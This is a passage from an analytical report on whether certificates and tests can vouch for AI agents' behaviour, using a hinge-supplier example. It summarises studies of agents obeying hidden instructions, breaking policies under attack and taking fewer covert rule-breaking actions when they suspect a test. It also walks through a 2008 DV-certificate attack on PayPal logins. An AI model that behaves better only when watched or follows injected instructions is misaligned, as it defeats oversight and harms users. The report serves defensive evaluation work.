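If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would reveal at least one leak. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. For 5,000 trials, that is 0.06%, or up to 600 leaks in a million negotiations. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but this test can't show whether it is.

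| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Leaks still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | about 600 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

Zhou uses the same formula to show that a security system that raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs could still have a false alarm rate of up to 3.3%, at 95% confidence.

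Whether 0.06% is low enough depends on how much a leak would cost. If a leak costs the hinge supplier $50,000, a 0.06% risk costs it an average of $30 per negotiation, which equals the entire profit on the order in the earlier example. If a leak costs $500, the average is 30 cents.

One leak in 5,000 trials disproves "never", but it raises the upper bound on the leak rate only from 0.06% to about 0.095%. A buyer therefore shouldn't conclude much if one vendor reports no failures and its competitor reports one.

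These figures hold only if the trials are independent. An auditor might reach 5,000 trials by running 50 scripts 100 times each. If the agent responds to each script in much the same way every time, the test provides little more information than 50 trials, which give an upper bound of 5.8%. Hsu and colleagues list the number of repeats an agent needs as an open research question.

### Untypical users and attackers

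The bound also holds only if real negotiations resemble the ones in the test. Suppose the agent never leaks prices in English but leaks them in 10% of negotiations in German, and only 10 of the auditor's 5,000 negotiations are in German. The test has a 35% chance of finding no leaks. If a furniture maker in Hamburg uses the agent entirely in German, it can expect 100,000 leaks in a million negotiations. The bound of 600 was correct for the auditor's mix of languages, but it doesn't apply to this customer.

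An attacker makes the mismatch much worse by choosing the inputs. Suppose one message in ten million always makes the agent reveal its prices. An auditor who tries 5,000 typical messages will almost certainly miss it. A competitor who finds it can use it in every negotiation, with a leak rate of 100%.

Attackers who haven't found a reliable trick can still succeed by trying many times. At a success rate of 0.06% per attempt, someone who makes 5,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. An auditor could run thousands of hostile tests instead of typical ones, but the result would apply only to attackers who behave like the auditor's testers. Attackers can learn from their failures, and new methods may appear after the test.

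### Reliability from run to run

A certificate based on tests would be more useful if agents behaved consistently. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define reliability as the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. They note that language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, and that their unreliability remains difficult to characterize scientifically. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

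Zhou repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine models from seven providers, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. In 15,120 comparisons, the average character match between two outputs from the same model was 54%, ranging from 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17% for Kimi K2.5. These figures measure identical text, not success at a task. Two answers that agree in substance can have a low match because they are worded differently, or because one extra word near the beginning shifts all the later characters. Still, a tester can't assume that an agent will respond to an input tomorrow exactly as it did today.

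Even a small failure rate also makes at least one failure likely over many tasks. Nguyen and Husain gave agents built on five models six ordinary university office tasks, such as looking up a record or combining information from two offices. With all security measures on, the agents succeeded in 83 of 90 trials, or 92%. An agent with a 92% chance of success on each of 20 independent tasks would complete all 20 about 19% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were well behind the best of 2026, so a current agent might do much better.

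### Policy violations under attack

The same five models differed widely when attacked. Nguyen and Husain hid an instruction in notes that the agents had to read, using five wordings and three repeats for each model. Two models followed the instruction every time, while another resisted it in 93% of trials. A test of one model would therefore have been of very little use for predicting how the others would behave, even though the agents did the same job.

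*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger public competition, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 attempts caused violations such as unauthorized access to data or prohibited financial actions. About one attempt in 30 succeeded, a rate over 50 times the upper bound from 5,000 clean trials. When the researchers ran a selection of the strongest attacks against 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of the policies tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

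These results come from skilled people trying to cause failures, so they don't estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use. They also cover only models from 2025 or earlier. A certifier could reasonably argue that newer models resist such attempts better, but it would need new tests to show by how much.

### Models that recognize tests

A test is misleading if an agent behaves better because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and scored how well each model told the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

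That study shows that models can often identify tests, but not that they act differently as a result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) provides evidence that they do. The researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, before and after training intended to reduce them. The rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks the situation is real.

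Under these conditions, a large test can miss rare mistakes. Suppose the purchasing agent leaks prices in 1% of negotiations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, its leak rate during testing is only 0.01%. It would then have a 61% chance of completing 5,000 trials without a leak, yet it would leak prices about 10,000 times in a million real negotiations.

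Auditors can make tests more realistic or sample records from real use. Hsu and colleagues propose a benchmark with hidden test cases. These should stop developers from preparing an agent for particular questions, but the agent might still notice that it is being tested. Hsu and colleagues list the safeguards needed against this as another open question.

### Model updates during a certificate's life

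A test result applies to the version the auditor tested, and in 2026 versions changed quickly. In June, the developers of TRACE, a proposed standard for recording what an agent ran, published a sample record for an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic released Fable 5 the same month, and by September Hsu and colleagues were using Claude Opus 5 to help draft their paper. If an agent using Sonnet 4.6 had received a 12-month certificate in June, at least two newer Anthropic models would have been available by September, with nine months left on the certificate.

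The vendor could keep using the tested model, but customers would probably want the better one, and providers eventually retire old versions. If the vendor switched, the results from Sonnet 4.6 might not predict the agent's behavior well. Nguyen and Husain's results show how much resistance to the same attack can vary between models.

Quarterly tests, as in AIUC-1, shorten the gap, and an Agent Reliability Profile lapses when a material change could affect the tested behavior. Retesting after every change would take far more work than signing a new certificate. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Repeating a 5,000-trial test after each update would take 2.6 million trials a year.

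An agent can also change without an update. Many agents store information from earlier tasks, and by December the purchasing agent has read thousands of messages since the auditor tested it in June. Chan and colleagues note that claims about future behavior could become outdated as an agent operates for longer.

### Certificates tied to an agent's tools

Engineers have proposed ways to detect some of these changes automatically. Zhou's "capability-bound certificate" commits an agent to a particular set of tools. It relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file or list, which changes if anyone alters the original even slightly. The check has four steps:

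1. The issuer lists each tool's name, version, permissions and a hash of its code.
2. It puts the list in a standard order, computes a single hash of the whole list and includes that hash in the signed certificate.
3. When the agent asks for access to something, the security software computes the hash again from the tools the agent currently has.
4. If the two hashes differ, the software refuses access until someone authorizes the new tools and issues a new certificate.

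If the furniture maker gave its purchasing agent a web browser in August, the July certificate would stop working. The certificate also names the approved model and version.

Zhou tested the design on a group of five cooperating research agents that used Anthropic's Claude models. The system detected all seven attacks, including adding a tool, replacing a tool's code and swapping the model. Three alternatives, including a standard login system and ordinary activity logs, detected none. The checks took about 10 milliseconds in a run of about 60 seconds and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed. But Zhou chose attacks that the design was meant to catch, so the results don't show how well it would detect attacks that someone else invented.

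The hash also misses some changes. For a tool whose code is secret, it covers only the public description, so the supplier could change the code without changing the hash. It leaves out conversations and memories, because otherwise every new message would invalidate the certificate. The agent that has read thousands of messages since June would therefore have the same hash as before.

To check that the agent used the model it declared, Zhou proposes running that model again on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. In an experiment with three open models, the researchers substituted copies secretly modified to misbehave in certain circumstances. The comparison detected at least 90% of the substitutions in every configuration tested. The check is harder with models whose output varies a lot between runs, and the verifier needs access to the same model version.

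Zhou describes a series of successful comparisons as a "safety certificate". After 200 matches, for example, one can be 99% confident that the outputs would differ noticeably on at most 2.3% of similar prompts. This certificate has the same weakness as the leak test. A hidden instruction that an attacker uses every day may lie in that 2.3%, or outside the tested kinds of prompt. If the approved model itself leaks prices, running it again will leak them again, and the outputs will match.

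### Attestation in the Agent Trust Infrastructure

Zhou's certificate helps whoever controls the agent's access to tools, but the hinge supplier is outside the company that runs the agent. Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) lets the receiving organization check what the caller is running. The caller's own certificate authority signs a description of the approved model, tools and instructions. Each request includes a signed report of those currently in use, and the receiver rejects the request if the report doesn't match the description.

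This would catch an employee or intruder who changed the purchasing agent without permission. It wouldn't stop the furniture maker from approving a different model in August and signing a new description. To know that an outside auditor had tested the current version, the supplier would need the auditor to sign the same description along with the test results.

The security experiments took place in a simulation of two organizations, with 14 kinds of attack. Nguyen and Husain planned 75 trials of each, using five models, five wordings and three repeats. They turned on the checks one group at a time, and a panel of five AI models judged whether each attack had been stopped. Attestation made a large difference to the attacks it targeted:

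| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Changing the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Hiding instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Attestation, together with checks on identity, certificates and database commands, raised the share of all attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The researchers inferred some of the figures behind those totals from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they measured at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before, and the checks added less than a thousandth of a second per request.

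The last row of the table matters most for claims about behavior. Attestation correctly showed that the model, tools and instructions were unchanged from the approved versions, yet the model followed hidden instructions in about half the trials.

The perfect scores also depend on an accurate report of what is running. In the experiments, the checks ran in the same program as the agent. In the software Nguyen and Husain released, the caller's computer measures itself. Someone who controls that computer could report the approved model while running another. The furniture maker normally controls that computer, so the supplier would have to trust the company whose agent it wanted to check.

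### The TRACE standard

Some processors from AMD, Intel and Nvidia can make such a report harder to fake. They can run software in a protected area and sign a measurement of what they loaded with a key held in the chip, so the computer's owner can't easily change the measurement.

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, uses this hardware to create records about agents. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced in August that it would provide neutral governance. Each record joins several facts under one signature. The sample record, for a payment-processing agent, includes:

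- the model's name and version, with a hash of its weights (the numbers that determine its responses)
- the processor's measurement of the software environment
- a hash of the rules in force and whether the software was enforcing them
- how sensitive the data was
- the number of tool calls, which was three, and a hash of the full list of calls.

A recipient can check the record without contacting its issuer. This could help settle the dispute over a leaked price. If the furniture maker kept the list of tool calls, an investigator could compare it with the hash to check that nobody had edited it, and could see which model and rules were in use at the time. The hash alone wouldn't show what the three calls did.

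The evidence covers only what ran on the protected hardware. Many companies send requests to a provider such as Anthropic instead of running their own models. If the furniture maker does this, its processor can't measure the model's weights, and the provider would have to supply its own proof.

TRACE was still a developer preview in June 2026. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which shows interest among developers, although automated systems often account for many such downloads. The foundation gives no test results, so TRACE does not yet have figures comparable to ATI's for attacks stopped.

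In *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, Poireault (2026) quotes a fairly modest claim for the standard from OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson: people may not always be able to predict how agents reason, but they can control what agents are allowed to do and prove what they did. A record of past actions and enforced limits is valuable, but the supplier can't tell from it how the agent will answer the next message.

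### Claims that an issuer can certify now

An issuer can already support several useful claims about the purchasing agent if it words them narrowly:

| Claim | Evidence | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture maker authorized this agent to buy hinges until 31 December | Company records, a director's confirmation and a signature from the agent's key | Whether the company will pay |
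| The agent has no credentials for making bank transfers | An inspection of its accounts and permissions | Whether someone grants access later |
| The ordering software rejects any order above $20,000 | A code review and tests, including a search for ways around the software | Whether the agent places several smaller orders |
| This version leaked no prices in 5,000 described test negotiations on stated dates | The test records and a precise description of the version | How it behaves with other users, attackers or versions |
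| The software that sent this request matches the tested version | Hardware attestation covering the agent and its model | How it responds to new inputs |

The first three could go into a certificate with ordinary engineering and good record-keeping. The fourth describes the past, so later events can make it irrelevant but not false. The fifth depends on still-new hardware and standards, and may not be possible yet for a model run by an outside provider.

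No available test supports claims such as "this agent will never reveal confidential prices" or "this agent resists hidden instructions" unless they are limited to specified circumstances. An issuer could give a failure rate instead, but it should also state the number of trials, who chose the inputs and which version it tested. A single level from 1 to 3 would omit all of this information.

Sometimes a company can redesign the agent so that a narrower claim is enough. The furniture maker could store each negotiation separately, have the software erase it after 24 hours, and give the purchasing agent nowhere else to save text, rather than rely on the agent to forget prices. An issuer could inspect and certify this arrangement. The supplier would know that the prices were gone the next day, though the agent could still repeat them before then if the software let it message anyone else.

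## How software and AI agents use certificates when they are the relying party

The experiments in which people overlooked the company name from an EV certificate may be poor evidence about agent certificates if software is the relying party. The hinge supplier's order system would read the level on every certificate and apply the same rule each time. But browsers are software too, and for years they read the EV tier without enforcing it.

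### EV and DV pages of the same site

Browsers warn about invalid certificates, but they give every page with a valid one the same access to the other pages of its site. They decide which pages may control each other by comparing "origins". An origin consists of the protocol (such as https), the host name and the port, a number that identifies a service on the server. The certificate's tier is not part of the origin, so two pages with the same origin can read and change each other completely even if their certificates are of different tiers.

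In 2008, Jackson and Barth, in *Beware of Finer-Grained Origins*, showed that this let an attacker with a DV certificate take over an EV page. One of their examples was PayPal, whose login page had an EV certificate. The attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker controls part of the victim's network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, and has a DV certificate for www.paypal.com that a CA issued by mistake.
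2. When the victim's browser requests a page from that address, the attacker answers with a different page. The DV certificate is valid, so the browser gives no warning.
3. The attacker keeps this page open in a background window and lets the browser's next connection through to the real PayPal.
4. The real login page appears with PayPal's verified name. The attacker's page has the same origin, so it can insert a script that copies the password.

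Even a visitor who checked for the verified name every time would have lost the password.

Zusman and Sotirov (2009), in *Sub-Prime PKI*, found a way to do this without inserting a script. The attacker relays the connection to the real site, so the login page loads with the EV name, and then cuts the connection. When the victim submits the password, the browser must open a new connection. The attacker answers this one with the DV certificate, reads the password, and tells the browser to send the same request again. The attacker relays the repeated request to the real site, where the login succeeds and the EV name returns. The name might flicker in the address bar, but it also flickered during genuine logins to Microsoft's Live.com.

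The attacker could also target victims who avoided logging in on the café's network, by planting an altered script in the browser's cache. The browser would then load that script when the victim visited PayPal from home. PayPal's EV page used scripts from paypalobjects.com, which had only a DV certificate, but browsers still displayed the EV name.

These attacks required a DV certificate for someone else's domain, which was possible to get. In 2008 Zusman obtained one for login.live.com by registering the address SSLCertificates@live.com with Microsoft's free email service. The CA Thawte accepted that address as proof of authority over the domain. Later that year, Sotirov and other researchers forged a CA certificate that could sign DV certificates for any site. A DV certificate was enough to attack EV sites too, although the researchers at first thought those sites were immune because the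 forged certificate couldn't sign EV certificates.

Jackson and Barth proposed a new kind of address, beginning with "httpev", that would accept only EV certificates. Zusman and Sotirov preferred that browsers track the certificate tier internally, since many sites contained fixed links beginning with "https". They also wanted browsers to hide the EV name on any page that loaded scripts from a DV site. Unless Google bought an EV certificate for Google Analytics, the many sites that used it would have had to give up either the service or the EV name.

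Fette (2009), who worked at Google, saw no point in enforcing the tier. Fette argued that if CAs could not be trusted to check domains properly, browsers had a much bigger problem and should start removing CAs. The objection is reasonable because a failed domain check endangers every site, and most sites don't have EV. But without enforcement, EV's extra checks gave a site no protection against this attack. In *handling STS header field extendability* (2012), a discussion on an IETF mailing list, PayPal's Brad Hill called EV "a brand awareness and consumer trust product" and said it was not a security boundary in browsers. In the same discussion, a co-author of the 2008 paper agreed that browsers should leave EV out of the origin, but supported letting a site tell browsers to accept only EV certificates for it.

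The hinge supplier could make the browsers' mistake if its system required level 3 to place an order but let any agent with a valid certificate for the furniture maker change the delivery address. A thief with a wrongly issued level 1 certificate could then wait for a genuine order and redirect the hinges. To prevent this, the system has to require level 3 for every message that can alter an order.

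### SmartScreen and EV code signing

Microsoft built software that acted on whether a certificate was EV. Developers can sign their programs with code-signing certificates, which CAs also sold in an EV version. When someone runs a downloaded program, a Windows service called SmartScreen looks up the reputation of the file and its signing certificate. Windows runs programs with a good reputation without a prompt, blocks those known to be malicious, and warns the user about unknown ones.

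In August 2012 Microsoft announced that a program signed with an EV certificate could have a good reputation immediately, even if SmartScreen had no record of the program or its publisher. Microsoft cited the more thorough investigation of EV applicants by CAs, and the requirement that developers keep the signing key in a hardware device, which made it harder to steal. A publisher that signed malicious code would still lose its reputation.

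This tier worked without users having to notice anything, but the automatic benefit also gave criminals a reason to want EV certificates. Recorded Future's *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise* reports that underground sellers asked $1,599 for an EV certificate with a SmartScreen reputation, compared with $299 for the cheapest code-signing certificate. Reputable CAs had issued the certificates. *P wave of malicious code signing* describes another seller, Balamut Service, that offered OV and EV certificates and advertised signing as a way to get malware past SmartScreen.

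Asking prices don't show how many criminals bought EV certificates, and some of the price difference may reflect how hard it is to pass the EV checks.

EV's automatic good reputation lasted from about 2013 to about 2019, according to Eric Lawrence of Microsoft (2024) in *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep*. Microsoft's root program stopped recognizing EV code signing as a separate category in February 2024, according to its *Program Requirements*. *Program Requirements* also states that all code-signing certificates will be treated equally, although drivers that run in the core of Windows must still meet EV requirements. The last step was to remove the EV codes from Microsoft's root list. Microsoft (2024) postponed this from August 2024 to February 2025 because CAs and others wanted more time.

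SmartScreen now rates publishers by their record. Microsoft says a new program may trigger warnings for several weeks, until it has hundreds of clean installations, and advises developers not to pay extra for EV just to avoid them. This rule disadvantages honest newcomers, as does eBay's minimum number of sales. A certificate is still useful because a publisher's good record carries over to new versions signed with it, while each unsigned update starts with no record. A marketplace could use certificates of any tier in the same way when it keeps a record of an agent's orders.

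### What systems for agents verify

Several systems already let a website or shop check an agent automatically. One is Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard in which an agent's operator signs the agent's web requests. The website can then verify which operator sent a request, but not whether a customer authorized it.

Payment companies add information about the purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed requests so that a shop can check whether Visa has approved the agent and whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents tokens that replace a customer's card number and work only for purchases the customer has allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the customer's instructions and the chosen purchase into signed records called mandates.

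These records can prove that an agent stayed within its authority, but not that it chose well. The signed record of a purchase would look normal even if the agent had been misled about the product. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) points out that AP2 limits what an agent can spend, but that a false statement about a product can still change what the agent buys.

"Know your agent" checks combine identity and permission with limits on the action itself. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, recommends three checks on every request with serious consequences:

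1. Who operates the agent? The service checks the operator's signature.
2. What did the customer allow? The permission must cover this exact action, and the customer must not have cancelled it.
3. Is the action within the service's own limits? These include spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes, the service sends the customer a receipt and a way to challenge or undo the action. The permission check may be hard to pass when one agent hands a task to another. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth, the common standard for giving software limited access to an account, works well for a single delegation but does not cover a chain of them.

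| System | What the recipient can verify | How it handles behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator signed the request | No claim |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa approved the agent, and whether it is browsing or paying | Visa admits or refuses the agent |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | That a registered agent is using an allowed payment token | Mastercard admits or refuses the agent |
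| AP2 | What the customer authorized and what the agent chose | Limits on the purchase |
| Loosemore's checks | The operator, the permission and the service's limits | Limits, confirmation and a way to undo |

As described, none of these systems gives an agent more freedom for doing better on behavioral tests. A program could easily enforce tiers based on such tests, but these designs control the agent's actions instead, which works even if an attacker has taken over a well-tested agent. Loosemore writes that no single badge will make an agent trustworthy.

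### A decision rule for the hinge supplier

Suppose an unfamiliar purchasing agent orders $1,000 worth of hinges for the furniture maker. The supplier's system could apply these rules in order:

1. Check the certificate's signature, issuer, expiry date and revocation status, and make the agent prove that it holds the matching key. If a check fails, offer only prepaid orders.
2. Check that the furniture maker's permission covers this purchase and amount. If it doesn't, ask the company.
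3. Apply the supplier's own credit limit to the company, counting orders from all its agents together.
4. Let the company cancel until the hinges leave the warehouse.
5. Consider the behavioral tier only if a serious risk remains and the issuer tested for that risk.

The first four rules are enough for most orders. The credit limit caps the supplier's loss if the furniture maker doesn't pay, and testing the agent's behavior provides little information about the company's finances.

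A tier could still save the supplier some work. Suppose a mistaken order costs it $400 in shipping and returns, and a confirmation call to the furniture maker costs $3 in staff time and catches 90% of mistakes. If *p* is the chance that an order is a mistake, the call is worth making when

*p* × $400 × 0.9 > $3.

If uncertified agents make mistakes in 2% of orders, the $3 call prevents an average of $7.20 in losses, so the supplier should make it. If certified agents make mistakes in only 0.5% of orders, the call prevents just $1.80 in losses, so the supplier should skip it. Skipping the call for a certified agent cuts the average cost per order from $3.20 (the call plus the mistakes it misses) to $2.

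The tier matters more when the agent asks for the supplier's confidential volume prices. A spending cap doesn't apply, the furniture maker may well have permitted the request, and nobody can undo a leak. If sharing these prices earns the supplier an extra $40 per negotiation and a leak costs $5,000, sharing makes sense when the risk of a leak is below 0.8%. An agent that leaked nothing in 5,000 relevant tests has an upper bound of 0.06% on that risk, as long as real negotiations resemble the tests and the version hasn't changed. The supplier could share its confidential prices with that agent and send only the public price list to an agent without such evidence.

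| Action | Protection without a tier | What evidence about behavior adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering on credit | Credit limit | Very little about whether the company will pay |
| Ordering standard hinges | Confirmation and cancellation | Fewer confirmation calls |
| Ordering custom-made hinges | Deposit and written approval | Fewer mistakes that nobody can return |
| Seeing confidential prices | A quote for this order only | An estimate of the risk of a leak before sharing |

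In Sharif's draft, "level 3" only gives permission to spend money, so the level alone wouldn't support any of these decisions. The supplier's program should look for a specific claim, such as a test result on price leaks for the current version. If that claim is missing, the program should treat the question as one it has no evidence on.

### Agents that present no certificate

The rule above depends on the agent identifying itself. Loosemore says some agents work through the customer's own browser or phone, so a website may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals the customer would send. Detection software can sometimes infer that a program is clicking, but it can't reliably show whether the customer authorized the program. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a person performed the action.

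Suppose an employee at the furniture maker logs in to the supplier's website and tells a browser agent to reorder hinges. The supplier's system doesn't detect the agent and treats it as an ordinary customer, so a rule that requires "level 3 or higher" for agents never runs.

Strict rules for declared agents could make this more common. If certified agents face more checks than people do, their owners have a reason to use the ordinary login instead. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser shopped in customers' accounts while disguising its automated activity as a person's. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as that user.

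The supplier can protect itself by applying the same limits to everyone. It could hold unusual orders from any account until a manager at the furniture maker approves them. The approval request should go to a phone or email account that the agent can't use, because an agent that controls the browser could click "Yes, I'm sure" itself. The supplier could also encourage agents to identify themselves by offering those that do benefits such as a faster ordering system or a higher credit limit.

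### Shopping agents and badges

So far the relying party has been an ordinary program that checks a signature and compares a value with a rule. A shopping agent built on a language model might instead read the words "certified agent" in a seller's description. Anyone can write those words, so it matters how the agent responds to them.

Unlike the people in the EV experiments, shopping agents respond strongly to some badges. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents a page of eight products, such as staplers or toothpastes, and asked them to choose one for a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags. The table shows what happened to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

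| Model | With "Overall Pick" tag | With "Sponsored" tag | Price increase that "Overall Pick" offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 8.9% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 8.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 7.9% | 138% |

Allouah and colleagues estimated these effects with a model in which each tag multiplies the odds that an agent chooses a product. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" multiplied the odds by *e*^1.06, or about 2.9, which would raise a 10% chance of being chosen to about 24%. The preference for "Overall Pick" remained when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so it didn't depend on the badge's appearance.

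The researchers had assigned the tags at random, so "Overall Pick" was unrelated to quality. The agents couldn't have known this, and it was reasonable for them to assume that a shop's recommendation meant something. But a shop could exploit that assumption to sell a poor product. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritize price, the tag's effect fell substantially.

Newer models with more precise instructions seem to rely less on badges. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine simulated marketplaces, where each request had one best answer, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in a neutral marketplace and 17.3% of the time when the marketplace used eight methods to promote other products. One method was to give those products favorable ratings,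 reviews or badges.

Badges were probably not the main cause of that fall. The researchers also tested each method alone on GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning level. In the neutral version of one marketplace, the model always chose the best product. Sponsored placement cut its success rate to 63.3%, while the method that included badges cut it by 1.7 to 10 percentage points. With all eight methods active, more reasoning raised the model's success rate from 51.7% to 90%.

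Agents also seem to make limited use of informative marks. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers, some of them controlled by a single fraudster who advertised poor cars as good ones. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputation scores, while the fraudulent sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buying agents did not use this gap systematically. When nine of the 12 sellers were fraudulent, those nine received 10% to 17% of the revenue. The buyers must therefore have avoided many bad deals, but a simple rule against low scores might have prevented more. In one setup, giving the buyers a more skeptical procedure cut the fraudulent sellers' share of revenue by about 30%.

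### False credentials

Some sellers will invent credentials. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for services such as restaurant meals, businesses added fake credentials to their descriptions, including a listing in the Michelin Guide. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses that made them.

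*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found much larger effects with skincare products. When ten products had identical ratings, prices and descriptions, three models recommended the one well-known brand every time. The researchers then added invented clinical evidence to an unknown brand in direct comparisons. The unknown brand beat the well-known one in 55% of trials with Claude Sonnet, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with about 4% without such claims. The false evidence may have worked so well because nothing else favored the unknown brand. More aggressive claims reduced Claude's rate to 8.8%.

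The advantage mostly disappeared when every unknown brand invented evidence. When only one of the nine did, the well-known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%, but when all nine did, its share recovered to 93.8%. A "certified" label that any seller can type would probably lose its value in the same way. Honest sellers would have to add it to keep up, and agents could then no longer use it to tell sellers apart.

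### Checked signatures and unchecked claims

A valid signature doesn't solve this problem if the agent misunderstands what the signature proves. Louck and colleagues gave coding agents 72 choices between two software packages. In one example, the description of a package with fewer downloads and an older release falsely claimed that its rival had been discontinued and that this package was the successor. Without any defense, the agents chose the package with the false claim all 72 times. When the researchers attached a valid signature, the agents still chose it 69 times, and half of their replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

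The signature was genuine, but it proved only who had published the package. The publisher could sign its own work without knowing anything about its rival's plans. Among other agents, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across eight model versions, and a separate group of 13 agents made the wrong choice in 50.7% of decisions.

Labeling each description with its publisher's name didn't help. In all 72 cases, the agent repeated the label and then relied on the false claim. Louck and colleagues had more success with a program that checked whether a publisher had "standing", meaning that it was entitled to make claims about the package. When they used this check to decide when to intervene, it stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of the 348 honest choices.

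This check does not catch publishers' false claims about themselves. A sales agent that falsely claimed to be certified would pass, because the claim is about its own certificate. Ordinary software has to verify the certificate to catch the false claim.

Suppose a shopper's agent is comparing bicycle sellers, and one seller's agent writes, "I am certified for safe payments." The shopping app should ignore that sentence, ask for the certificate and verify it as the hinge supplier's system would. It can then give the shopper's agent the result, the issuer's name and the exact claim in a separate field that sellers can't edit.

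The shopper's agent might still read too much into a genuine certificate, as people do with the padlock. For example, it might take a certificate about payments as evidence that the bicycle is well made. Rules that the app enforces outside the language model, such as refusing payment after a revocation, would apply no matter how persuasive the seller's messages were.
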